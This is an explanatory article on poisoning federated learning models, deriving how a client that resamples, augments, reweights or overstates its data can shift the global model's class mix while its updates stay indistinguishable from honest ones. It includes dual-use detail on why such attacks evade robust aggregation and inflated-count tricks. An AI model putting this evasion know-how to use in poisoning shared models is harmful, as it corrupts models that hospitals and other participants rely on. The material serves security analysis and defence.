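# How adversarial clients shift a federated model by resampling and augmenting their data

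## Federated learning and what a client controls

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties, such as phones, hospitals or banks, hold and do not share. Each party trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) with phone data in mind, including the photos people take and everything they type, even passwords.

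The parties in federated learning are called clients, the model they share is the global model, and what a client sends back is its update. Federated learning is called cross-device when a very large number of phones each hold a little data, and cross-silo when a few organisations each hold a lot.

Keeping the data with the clients protects privacy because the server never handles the raw examples. It also gives each client sole control over what it trains on. A client can drop some examples, repeat others or add altered copies without anyone else seeing the changes.

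### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, divides a round into five steps:

1. The server picks some of the eligible clients. A phone may qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. These clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and so computes an update.
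4. The server collects the updates and combines them, usually by averaging.
5. The server applies the result to the global model, and the next round begins.

For the mathematics, let $w$ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, and $n$ is the total over all clients taking part. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on one example, and $F_k(w)$ is the average loss over the examples of client $k$. Training tries to make the following quantity small:

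$$f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

This is the average loss over everybody's examples, written as if they lay in one pile. McMahan and colleagues describe two ways of reducing it. In the simpler one, FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, the direction in which its average loss rises fastest at the current model $w_t$. The server averages the gradients and takes one step the other way, with a step size $\eta$:

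$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

In FedAvg the client does more work before it reports. It starts from $w_t$, splits its data into small batches and takes a gradient step on each batch, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell(w; b)$ is the loss on batch $b$. It may go through its whole dataset several times. It then returns its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server averages the models:

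$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

FedSGD is the special case of FedAvg in which each client takes one gradient step per round on all its data. Taking more local steps greatly reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues split the MNIST images of handwritten digits among 100 clients, 600 images each, and had ten clients take part in each round. FedSGD needed 626 rounds to reach 99% test accuracy, while FedAvg, with five passes over the data in batches of ten, needed 20. At those settings, a client takes 300 gradient steps per round, and the server receives only the final weights.

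The client weight $n_k/n$ makes every example count equally across clients, so a client with 600 examples counts six times as much as one with 100. With these weights, the averaged gradient in FedSGD equals the gradient over the pooled data. This equality assumes that each client reports $n_k$ truthfully and uses each example once. A client that repeats the examples of one class ten times and still reports its original $n_k$ keeps the same weight but sends a different gradient.

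A client can also misreport $n_k$. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists a "disguised small data attack", in which a client trains on a small dataset and passes it off as a large one to collect a bigger reward. A server can prevent this by giving all clients equal weight, but then each example in a small dataset counts more than each example in a large one. Equal weights also don't stop a client from changing its class mix, the share of each label in its data.

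### Honest clients already differ

Honest clients rarely have the same class mix, so a different mix doesn't by itself make a client stand out. The table gives an invented example of three honest hospitals that train a model on chest X-rays.

| Client | Examples | Client weight | Normal | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (general) | 600 | 0.6 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Hospital B (emergency) | 300 | 0.3 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
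| Hospital C (lung clinic) | 100 | 0.1 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| All three together | 1,000 | 1.0 | 65% | 23% | 12% |

Hospital C has the smallest weight but half of all the tuberculosis images, so its updates will rightly pull the model towards recognising tuberculosis far more than A's or B's will.

Such data is usually called non-IID, or heterogeneous, meaning that the examples on different clients are not independent draws from one common distribution. Write $P_k(x,y)$ for the distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ on client $k$. It factors into $P_k(x \mid y)\,P_k(y)$, where the first factor describes how each class looks and the second how common it is. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* uses the term label distribution skew for the case where $P_k(y)$ differs between clients and $P(x \mid y)$ does not. For example, photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or from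 zoos, but a kangaroo looks much the same in either. Clients can also differ in how a class looks, in which label they give to the same input, or in how much data they have, and real datasets probably contain a mixture of these differences.

Surveys do not all define label skew the same way. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a difference in $P(y \mid x)$, the label given the input, although its example of hospitals that specialise in different diseases is most naturally read as a difference in $P(y)$. A client that drops or repeats whole classes at random changes $P_k(y)$ but leaves the inputs within each class distributed as before, as label skew among honest clients does. Flipping labels changes $P_k(y \mid x)$, because the client attaches wrong labels to its inputs.

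Skewed data hinders training even when every client is honest. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to clients whose local objectives diverge, so that their updates point in different directions. McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case by sorting the MNIST images by digit and distributing them so that most clients had only two digits. FedAvg then took 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 20 on evenly mixed data with the same settings. A server that rejected every client with a skewed class mix would have excluded nearly all the clients in this test.

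### What the server sees

In the plain protocol the server receives two things from a client in each round:

- the update, a list of as many numbers as the model has parameters (about 1.66 million for the larger of the MNIST networks above);
- the number of examples that the client reports.

The server does not receive the client's examples, their labels or the number of examples in each class. It also receives no record of which examples the client drew during training, how often it drew them, or what weight it gave them in the loss.

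An update carries traces of the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues point out that for some simple text models, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed, and Raj P V and colleagues describe attacks that recover private labels from gradients. A server can therefore sometimes estimate a client's class mix from its update, but it cannot determine from the update why the client has that mix. An update that reflects a high share of tuberculosis cases could equally come from a lung clinic or from a general hospital that has discarded most of its normal X-rays.

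Many systems use secure aggregation to hide even individual updates from the server. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each message then looks like noise, but the masks cancel in the sum, so the total is still correct. If clients multiply their updates by their counts $n_k$ before masking, the server needs only the sum of the counts, not each client's count.

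Masking clients' updates protects their privacy, but *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of attacks on training data, concludes that it also makes it impossible to screen incoming models for corruption. Anonymity also limits inspection, though less severely. Averaging does not require knowing who sent each update, so clients can send their updates through an anonymising network. The server then cannot follow one client's behaviour from round to round.

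### The attacker

The damage an attacker can do depends first on how many clients it controls and how often they take part. A single phone among hundreds of millions may train once or never, because the server samples only a few thousand devices per round. One of five equally large hospitals has a fifth of the weight in every round, and it can watch how the global model responds and adjust its class mix. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* likewise notes that control of one client may be insignificant among devices but enormous among silos such as hospitals. An attacker can increase its share by coordinating several clients or by registering fake ones, which is called a Sybil attack.

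Experiments have often made assumptions that favor the attacker. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) argues that the poisoning literature makes unrealistic assumptions about the percentage of compromised clients, the total number of clients and the type of system. An accuracy loss measured with a large minority of malicious clients is therefore weak evidence about a keyboard model trained across millions of phones, though it may be quite good evidence about a model trained by a consortium of hospitals.

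The server sends the global model to every participant, so a malicious client can inspect the model's parameters and test it class by class on its own data. However, the client holds only a small part of the training data and does not know how the other clients' data are distributed, so it can only guess how far changing its own data will shift the averaged model.

Attackers differ in how much of a client they can access. An attacker may reach only the data, for instance by influencing what a device records, or may also control the device's training program. Raj P V and colleagues list the loss function, learning rate, batch size and number of local passes among the settings an adversarial participant can choose. Deleting or copying files is enough to change the class mix, but an attacker who controls the program can get the same result without touching a file, by changing how often the program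 draws each example or how much each example counts in the loss.

The last element is the attacker's aim. Most surveys describe two. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, and a targeted attack changes its behaviour on chosen classes or inputs while leaving the rest intact. The two can overlap, since an attack on a class that makes up most of the test data is in effect untargeted. A third aim is gain, where a client wants a model that works better for its own users or a reward for work it did not do. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues separate malicious from exploitative intent, but they count only free-riding (taking the global model without contributing properly to it) as exploitative. They class data poisoning as malicious. A hospital that overweights its most common disease to get a better model for its own patients fits neither category well.

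### Data poisoning and model poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data and then trains normally, while in model poisoning it manipulates the update directly and can send any numbers. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for considering model poisoning stronger, which is that the update need not correspond to ordinary local training.

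Data poisoning is formally a special case of model poisoning, because every data-poisoning attack ends in an altered update. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treated it as an open question whether poisoned data could even approximately imitate a crafted update. The survey conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger but reported no known formal statement of this. However, it also noted that many more clients may be able to tamper with data than with updates.

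Resampling is a form of data poisoning. Giving a class more weight in the loss fits that definition slightly less well, because it changes the training code and not the dataset. In FedSGD, resampling and reweighting are equivalent, since an example that appears twice in the average contributes exactly what it would with double weight. Whether the client also enlarges its update before sending it matters more. Enlarging the update is model poisoning, and an experiment that combines it with resampling cannot isolate the effect of resampling.

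An attacker limited to real examples and real training can do less damage but is harder to detect. Model-poisoning attackers have to design their updates to look honest. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* describes how the ALIE attack uses statistics of the honest updates to keep each coordinate in a plausible range, and how the Min-Max attack limits the greatest distance between the malicious update and any honest one. A client that only resamples sends an update that an honest client with the same class mix could have sent. How much this protects the attacker depends on whether such honest clients exist, and in the hospital example one does. Such honest clients also complicate robust aggregation, which uses averaging rules meant to limit the influence of a malicious minority.

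Recent surveys do not treat resampling as a kind of attack. Raj P V and colleagues divide data poisoning in federated learning into four groups:

- attacks built around labels, which either falsify them or keep them and alter the inputs;
- synthetic poisoned samples, which the attacker makes with a generative model;
- data from outside the original distribution;
- collusion between several clients.

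This part of the survey does not list changing the proportions of unaltered, correctly labelled examples. The closest entries are elsewhere in it. Free-riders train on a limited part of their data to save computation, without targeting a particular class. Selfish clients make the global model favour their own distribution, but they do so through partial model replacement, a form of model poisoning.

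Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, who screened 2,002 papers and kept 217, classify data poisoning by whether it is targeted and whether the labels stay correct. Resampling would technically count as a clean-label attack, since every example keeps its true label, but the clean-label attacks they describe all alter the inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Raj P V and colleagues call clean-label poisoning unfeasible on non-IID data. Whether or not that conclusion holds for altered images, it should not be extended to resampling, which is easier to hide when honest clients differ more from one another.

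## How resampling and augmentation change a client's class mix

The data a client stores can have one class mix and the data it trains on another, and only the latter shapes its update. Write $p(y)$ for the share of class $y$ in the stored data. Let $r(y)$ be the average number of times that one pass of training uses an example of class $y$, so that ordinary training has $r(y)=1$ for every class. The effective class mix is

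$$q(y) = \frac{r(y)\,p(y)}{\sum_j r(j)\,p(j)}$$

The denominator makes the shares add up to one. Only the ratios between the values of $r$ matter, so a client that uses every class three times as often keeps its old mix. Resampling can't add a class that the client doesn't hold, because that class's share stays at zero whatever $r$ is.

Hospital A from the earlier example has 480 normal X-rays, 90 of pneumonia and 30 of tuberculosis. To imitate the lung clinic's mix of 20%, 20% and 60%, it has to use each normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis image in the ratio 0.25 to 1.33 to 12. It could keep 120 normal images, repeat a third of the pneumonia images to reach 120, and use each tuberculosis image twelve times, giving 600 entries from 240 different images. It could also keep all 30 tuberculosis images and only ten from each of the other classes, which leaves 50 entries. The two datasets have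 the same effective class mix but are unlikely to train equally good models.

### Four ways to change the mix

A client can set $r(y)$ by dropping, copying or augmenting examples, or by weighting them in the loss. These methods have different side effects.

| Method | $r(y)$ | Distinct examples | Look of the class | Number of examples to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | Below 1 | Fewer | Same, if the client drops examples at random | Lower |
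| Exact duplication | Above 1 | Same | Same | Same, or higher if copies count |
| Loss weighting | Any value | Same | Same | Same |
| Augmentation | Above 1 | More files, but no new originals | Altered | Same, or higher if altered copies count |

Random dropping matters in the first row because a client that chooses examples by difficulty also changes what the class looks like.

Duplicating examples and weighting their loss are equivalent in FedSGD, but they can have different effects when training takes many steps on small random batches, as in FedAvg. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares the two as ways to correct a biased sample. Both give the same expected gradient, but with different variance. Resampling draws a rare class more often, whereas weighting draws it as rarely as before but multiplies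 each of its gradients by $r(y)$, so training occasionally takes a much larger step. In one of the paper's simulations, a group made up 10% of the data and should have made up 60%, which requires a weight of six. Both methods started near the correct solution, but weighted training soon left it while training on resampled data stayed close. A client that weights a very rare class heavily may therefore send a more erratic update than one that duplicates that class's images.

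Augmentation makes new files by altering old examples. *Astraea* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a system for honest clients with unbalanced data, uses random shifts, rotations, shears and zooms. A class augmented this way contains tilted and enlarged images that the client never collected, so $P(x \mid y)$ changes along with $P(y)$. The copies also resemble one another, and Duan and colleagues warn that too many similar examples make overfitting more likely, meaning the model fits the particular images instead of the class.

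### One client's effect on the federation

Let $\alpha_k$ be the weight of client $k$ and $q_k(y)$ its effective class mix. The effective class mix of the whole federation is the weighted average

$$Q(y) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, q_k(y)$$

If one client with weight $\alpha$ changes its class mix from $p$ to $q$ and all client weights stay the same, the federation's share of class $y$ changes by $\alpha\,(q(y)-p(y))$. This formula describes the data behind the averaged update, and the model's accuracy need not change in proportion.

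Suppose ten clients hold 1,000 examples each, with 100 in each of ten classes. One client cuts class 0 from 100 examples to 10 and augments class 1 from 100 to 190. It still has 1,000 examples, so its weight is still 10%, but its own mix is now 1% class 0 and 19% class 1. Across all ten clients, there are now 910 examples of class 0 and 1,090 of class 1 out of 10,000, so the overall shares change only slightly, from 10% each to 9.1% and 10.9%.

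Even if the client drops class 0 entirely, that class's share of the federation falls only to 9%, because the other nine clients still hold 900 examples of it. If the client trains only on class 1, class 1's share rises to 19%. The second shift is larger because the client can put its entire weight on one class but can remove only what it contributed. In *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (2023), the attacker computed a target update from a similarly extreme mix containing only classes 0 and 1, which sets $r(y)$ to zero for the other eight. The attacker also predicted other clients' updates, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of resampling. The paper suggests that a less extreme dataset might make the attack subtler.

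The limits are looser when one client holds most of a rare class. Suppose 600 of a federation's 10,000 examples belong to one class, and the attacker holds 500 of them. If it replaces all 500 with examples of other classes, the class's share falls from 6% to 1%. The attacker could do this with a weight of only 5%, if those 500 examples were all its data, because the fraction of the class it can remove depends on how much of that class it holds. The lung clinic could likewise halve the hospitals' tuberculosis share by replacing its own tuberculosis images.

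A server that checked only client weights would miss this kind of influence. The influence would also be hard to detect from class counts, because most clients have few examples of a rare class.

### Inflated dataset size

So far the attacker's weight has stayed fixed. Suppose the client in the ten-client example keeps its mix of 1% class 0 and 19% class 1, but augments its data to 10,000 examples and reports that number. A server that weights clients by dataset size gives it 10,000/19,000 of the total weight, or 53%. The federation's share of class 0 falls to 5.3% and that of class 1 rises to 14.7%.

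At this size, 1% of the client's data is 100 examples, the same number of class-0 images it started with. The client can train on all of them and still nearly halve class 0's share of the federation's data, because it now has more examples of the other classes.

The client has lied in reporting 10,000 if the protocol counts original examples, but not if it counts entries in the training set. Even in the second case, the server gives the client far more influence than its data justify. The FedAvg formula doesn't specify which to count, so a careful protocol has to define the reported number.

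*Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which one client claimed to have three times as much data as it did, without falsifying labels or changing its training data. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round. If all ten had equal amounts of data, the false claim would raise that client's weight from 10% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell by 2.58% with FedAvg and by up to 3.79% with three other training methods. The clients had different class mixes, and Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to the extra influence of a client whose data differ from the rest. They report only overall accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show which classes lost accuracy.

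A client that claims enough examples also defeats averaging rules that would otherwise limit an attacker. In *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020) let one client claim 10 million examples. This gave it more than 99% of the total weight in their MNIST test, where 100 clients shared 60,000 images. Whenever the server trusted the reported sizes, accuracy fell under the ordinary mean, the median and the trimmed mean, which discards extreme values before averaging. The attackers also used false labels or reversed the sign of the model, and the inflated count amplified these attacks.

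Such a claim is easy to notice, so in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) tested a less conspicuous one, in which attackers pass off a small dataset as a normal one. Twenty clients trained on CIFAR-10. Honest clients had 2,500 images each and attackers had 100, but the server gave all clients equal weight. Each attacker's image therefore counted 25 times as much as an honest client's, as if the attacker's dataset contained 25 copies of it.

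With eight attackers among twenty clients, accuracy fell by 20% under two aggregation rules that discard outlying updates. Label flipping and sign flipping reduced it by only 2% to 5% under the same rules. All clients drew their images at random from the same pool, so the attackers' class mix was close to everyone else's. The harm must have come mainly from training on so few distinct images, which the effective class mix doesn't measure. Because attackers made up such a large share of the clients, the result is little evidence of what happens when a single client repeats a few hundred examples.

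### Other attacks that can look similar

Label flipping can produce the same class counts as resampling, so a server couldn't tell the two apart from label counts even if it had them. In the ten-client example, a client that relabels 90 of its 100 class-0 images as class 1 ends up with 10 examples labelled 0 and 190 labelled 1, the same as the resampling client. But 90 of those 190 labels are false, and they train the model to mistake class 0 for class 1. The resampling client gives the model fewer examples of class 0 but adds no false labels.

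*Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) measures targeted label flipping from class 1 to class 0 by the fraction of class-1 test examples that the model classifies as class 0. This suits flipping, because the attacker chooses which wrong label the model should give. It can understate the damage from resampling, since the model may mistake an undersampled class for any of several others.

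Feature perturbation changes the inputs but not the labels or their shares, so $q(y)$ equals $p(y)$ and only $P(x \mid y)$ changes. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), attackers move selected features of benign examples towards extreme values typical of malicious ones, while keeping the benign label. The model then learns to treat malicious inputs with those values as benign. As the number of attacking nodes grew, the attack succeeded more often, while accuracy on clean data stayed nearly constant.

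A trigger attack changes both the input and the label of an example. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), which studies a poisoned public dataset rather than federated learning, defines it as replacing $(x_i, y_i)$ with $(\tilde{x}_i, t)$, where $\tilde{x}_i$ contains the trigger and $t$ is the class the attacker wants the model to output. If the attacker does this to a random fraction $\rho$ of the data, the share of class $t$ rises from $p(t)$ to $(1-\rho)\,p(t)+\rho$. With ten equal classes and $\rho$ at 10%, that is 19%, the same as the share of class 1 in the resampling example. A changed class mix can therefore be a side effect of a trigger attack, but the attack works because of the trigger.

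An attacker can enlarge its update after training, whatever its class mix. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* includes a model-replacement attack in which the attacker multiplies its update by ten. If the attacker is one of ten equal clients, its enlarged update enters the average at full strength, while the other nine keep their combined weight of 90%. If it instead claims to have ten times as much data, its weight rises to 53% and the others' combined weight falls to 47%. An inflated count cannot raise a client's weight above 100%, but a client can multiply its update by any number unless the server limits the update's size.

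Some attacks combine label flipping with oversampling. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) studies attacks on models that generate images for a requested label. The attackers flip labels and then give the flipped examples a weight above one, which the paper equates with sampling each example that many times. The extra weight goes to the falsely labelled examples rather than to a whole class, so the paper's results are evidence about amplified label flipping.

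### Clean labels and clean samples

The term "clean-label" is too broad to be useful here because it covers both resampling and feature perturbation. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, points out that a clean label doesn't imply a clean sample. Only one attack in the survey leaves the samples completely unmodified. It changes the order in which training sees them, and it lowered test accuracy by as much as 64%. Every example still appears once per full pass, so the effective class mix is unchanged, but the attack shows that correctly labelled, unmodified examples can do harm through the way training uses them.

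Qiu proposes three conditions for a clean sample:

- making it requires no control over the labelling;
- human labellers would give it the label it has;
- it contains no specific feature information taken from a target example.

Dropping or duplicating examples passes the test of whether each example still matches its label, since every remaining example is an original. Ordinary augmentation usually passes too, though rotation can turn a handwritten 6 into a 9. But some harmful feature perturbations also pass. An attacker can add harmful noise to an image without copying anything from a target, and people may still recognise the digit. A stricter test, whether the client changed the example at all, works better here. Downsampling, duplication and loss weighting pass this stricter test, so they are clean-sample operations, while augmentation is only a clean-label operation.

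*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes a more powerful adversary who may add any correctly labelled example, including examples from outside the true distribution. A company might, for instance, supply truthful articles that favour its brand. A resampling client is a restricted version of this adversary because it can choose only among examples it already has, but selection alone can still mislead, even when every example is correctly labelled.

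### Honest clients that change their mix

Dropping examples fits a long-standing definition of poisoning. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) defines poisoning attacks as inserting, editing or removing training points to modify the model's decision boundaries, and notes that this amounts to altering the distribution of the training data. But honest clients also insert and remove points, often to move a decision boundary.

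Honest clients can also shift the federation's class mix, most clearly by rebalancing their data. Suppose Hospital A resamples its X-rays so that each of its three classes makes up a third, hoping for a model that misses fewer rare cases. If its weight stays at 60%, the federation's tuberculosis share rises from 12% to 29%, and the share of normal images falls from 65% to 37%. The attacker in the ten-client example shifted two classes by only 0.9 percentage points each, so the size of a shift can't be used to tell attackers from honest clients.

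There are good reasons to rebalance data with the same augmentation and downsampling that an attacker would use. Duan and colleagues found that accuracy was 7.92 percentage points lower when a federation's handwritten characters followed the letter frequencies of English than when the classes were balanced. In *Astraea*, clients send their class counts to the server, which calculates the average count $\bar{C}$. For each class with a smaller count $C_y$, every client makes $(\bar{C}/C_y)^a$ augmented versions of each example, where $a$ controls the strength of the augmentation. *Self-Balancing Federated Learning With Global Imbalanced Data in Mobile Systems* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the system that combines augmentation with downsampling.

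The difference is that the server sets the amount of augmentation openly, by one rule for all clients. A client that follows the rule is honest, even when the rule produces a bad result. With $a=2$, a class at a tenth of the average count gets 100 new versions of each example and ends up ten times larger than average. Accuracy on the handwritten characters dropped significantly at that setting. The scheme also depends on truthful class counts, which the server can't check any more than it can check the total.

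Filtering is harder to judge, because the client may not know that it is changing its class mix. Suppose Hospital B discards blurred X-rays, and pneumonia patients in its emergency department often can't hold still. If this removes 40% of its pneumonia images and 10% of the others, its pneumonia share falls from 40% to 31%. An attacker could discard the same files and call them blurred. Reapplying the stated quality rule to the original images would show whether it removes the same ones, but this requires access to the images. Even if it does, someone might have chosen the rule for its effect on the pneumonia share.

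A client whose data are naturally skewed hasn't resampled, so $r(y)$ is one for every class and $q$ equals $p$. An attacker has resampled, but this may not be visible in its class mix. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *An Experimental Study of Class Imbalance in Federated Learning*, compare a client's class counts with the federation's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions match. In their simulations with ten balanced classes overall, clients that held only five classes scored 0.71, and clients with two scored 0.45. The attacker in the ten-client example scores 0.94, so its class mix is closer to its federation's than theirs were. To simulate unbalanced data, Xiao and Wang also downsampled, in one case keeping one in 60 images of four of the digits. An attacker that downsampled the same way would have the same data as their honest clients.

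Whether a client counts as having resampled its data depends on what is taken as its original dataset. A hospital that connects only its lung ward to the federation and uses that data unchanged has a skewed dataset and an $r(y)$ of one. If it connects the whole hospital and then drops the other wards' images, it trains on the same examples but counts as having resampled.

One might instead judge a client's changes by whether they move the training mix towards the mix the model will meet in use. Duan and colleagues trace the loss of accuracy to a mismatch between those two. This test would identify some harmful changes, but it can't separate honest clients from attackers. The excessive augmentation in *Astraea* did harm without malice, and an attacker promoting its chosen class might happen to correct an imbalance. Hospitals with different patients may also disagree about which mix the model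 should serve.

Without a rule about sampling, only intent separates an attacker from an honest client that makes the same changes, and the server can't observe intent. A rule can forbid resampling or require clients to declare it. A client that breaks the rule has done something wrong whatever its motive, even if it is a well-meaning hospital that rebalances its data in secret. A false example count is the easiest case to judge because it misstates a fact, as long as the protocol says whether copies count.

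## How a changed class mix alters the gradient and the model

In FedSGD a client sends the average of its examples' gradients, so its class mix acts on the update as a set of weights. Let $G_y(w)$ be the mean gradient of the client's examples of class $y$ at the current model $w$. Grouping the examples by class gives

$$g(w) = \sum_y q(y)\,G_y(w)$$

Without resampling, the weights would be the stored shares $p(y)$. Resampling therefore changes the client's gradient by

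$$\Delta g(w) = \sum_y \bigl(q(y)-p(y)\bigr)\,G_y(w)$$

*Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) splits the gradient by class in this way to explain why training suffers when honest clients have different class mixes.

In the ten-client example, the attacker moves nine percentage points of its data from class 0 to class 1, so $\Delta g = 0.09\,(G_1 - G_0)$. The server's average changes by a tenth of that, $0.009\,(G_1 - G_0)$. This shift has little effect if the two class gradients point in nearly the same direction, and far more if they point in opposing directions, as they usually do for two classes that the model confuses.

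Both formulas assume that the client leaves $G_y$ alone. Loss weighting and copying every example of a class equally often meet this condition exactly. Random downsampling meets it only on average, because the examples that remain are a random sample of the class. Augmentation breaks it, and so does picking examples by difficulty. If $G'_y$ is the mean gradient of class $y$ on the altered data, the full change is

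$$\Delta g = \sum_y \bigl(q(y)-p(y)\bigr)\,G_y + \sum_y q(y)\,\bigl(G'_y-G_y\bigr)$$

The last sum can be large even if the class mix stays the same.

### The push on the output layer

The effect is easiest to calculate in the last layer of a classifier. This layer computes a score for each class, the logit $z_c$, and part of each logit is a constant that training adjusts, the output bias $b_c$. The softmax function turns logits into predicted probabilities:

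$$s_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log s_y(x)$ for an example with label $y$, or written out, $-z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to $z_c$ is $s_c(x)-1$ if $c$ is the true label and $s_c(x)$ if it isn't. Because $b_c$ is simply one of the terms in $z_c$, it has the same derivative. Averaging over the data the client trains on gives

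$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial b_c} = \bar{s}_c - q(c)$$

where $\bar{s}_c$ is the mean probability that the model assigns to class $c$. The gradient of an output bias is thus the share of the class that the model predicts minus the share that the client trained on. *GDBR* (2024) uses the same derivative to recover private labels from gradients.

Chen and Vikalo (2024) point out in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* that a randomly initialised model with $N$ classes gives each class a probability of about $1/N$. With ten classes, $\bar{s}_c$ is 0.1. The honest clients in the ten-client example also have $q(c)=0.1$, so they send a gradient of zero for every output bias. The attacker sends $0.1-0.01=+0.09$ for class 0 and $0.1-0.19=-0.09$ for class 1. Averaging the clients equally leaves +0.009 and −0.009. The server steps against the gradient, so the bias of class 0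 falls and that of class 1 rises.

This push is small. With a step size of 0.1, it changes the gap between the two biases by 0.0018 per round, so a gap of 0.18 would take 100 rounds even if the push kept its initial strength. The push weakens as the model adjusts, and the averaged bias gradient reaches zero once the model's mean prediction for each class equals that class's share of the federation's data, which is 9.1% for class 0 and 10.9% for class 1. Repeating the attacker's update every round does not move the biases past that point.

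The push also weakens as the model learns to tell the classes apart. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01. The attacker's mean prediction for class 0 is then $0.01\times0.91+0.99\times0.01=0.019$, and its gradient for that bias is 0.009, a tenth of what it sent at the start. A model that was certain and correct on every example would get no push, whatever the class mix. Chen and Vikalo call the probability a model gives to a wrong class its erroneous confidence. In their formula for the bias update, the class counts are always multiplied by this quantity.

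The changed class mix affects the other weights of the last layer similarly, because for each example their gradient is the bias gradient multiplied by the features from the earlier layers. The earlier layers change too, but their gradients depend on the architecture and have no comparably simple formula.

### The effect on an ideal classifier

Where training ends up is easier to derive for an ideal classifier, one that outputs the exact probability of each class given the input. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to $P(x\mid y)\,Q(y)$, where $Q(y)$ is the federation's effective class mix. For classes 0 and 1, the log-odds are therefore

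$$\log\frac{P(0\mid x)}{P(1\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid 0)}{P(x\mid 1)} + \log\frac{Q(0)}{Q(1)}$$

Resampling whole classes at random changes only the last term, which was zero when both classes had a 10% share. With shares of 9.1% and 10.9%, it is $\log(0.091/0.109)=-0.18$. If the attacker inflates its dataset to 10,000 examples, the shares become 5.3% and 14.7% and the term is −1.03.

Every image's log-odds shift by the same amount, but few images change class. If the classifier found an image equally likely to be class 0 or class 1, with no other class in question, the probability of class 0 falls from 50% to 45.5% in the basic attack and to 26% with the inflated dataset. An image that was 55% likely to be class 0 is still classified as class 0 in the basic attack, but with the inflated dataset it would have needed to be at least about 74% likely. Images that clearly belong to one class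 are classified as before. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how many images are ambiguous, which the class mix alone can't determine. The loss is probably small for handwritten digits and larger for chest X-rays, where two diseases can look alike.

Real networks follow the formula only roughly. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) uses the same relation in reverse, to remove the effect of a skewed training set, and notes that the ideal model it requires is unattainable in practice. The model must at least be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the class mix from the model's predictions rather than from class counts, because the predictions can imply a different mix from that of the training data. A resampling attack may therefore shift a real network by more or less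 than the reference value of −0.18.

Augmentation makes the formula even less reliable. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) derives an extra term for each class when the examples within a class differ between training and use. Tilted and enlarged copies can cause such a difference. The extra term may strengthen or counteract the shift caused by the changed class mix.

### How far one client can move the class mix

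A client's weight limits how far it can move the federation's class mix. The usual measure here is total variation distance, which *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. For class mixes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_y |q(y)-p(y)|$$

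The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ is zero for identical mixes and one for mixes with no class in common. An attacker of weight $\alpha$ shifts the federation's mix by $\alpha(q-p)$, which is a distance of $\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ and so can't exceed $\alpha$. In the ten-client example, the bound is 0.1 and the attacker moves the mix by 0.009. If the attacker also inflates its example count, the bound becomes its new weight, 0.53, and the shift is 0.047.

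The change in the gradient, $\Delta g$, has a similar limit. The classes whose shares grow gain a total of $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$, and the others lose the same amount, so the length of $\Delta g$ is at most $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ times the greatest distance between any two class gradients. The server's averaging multiplies this limit by $\alpha$ again.

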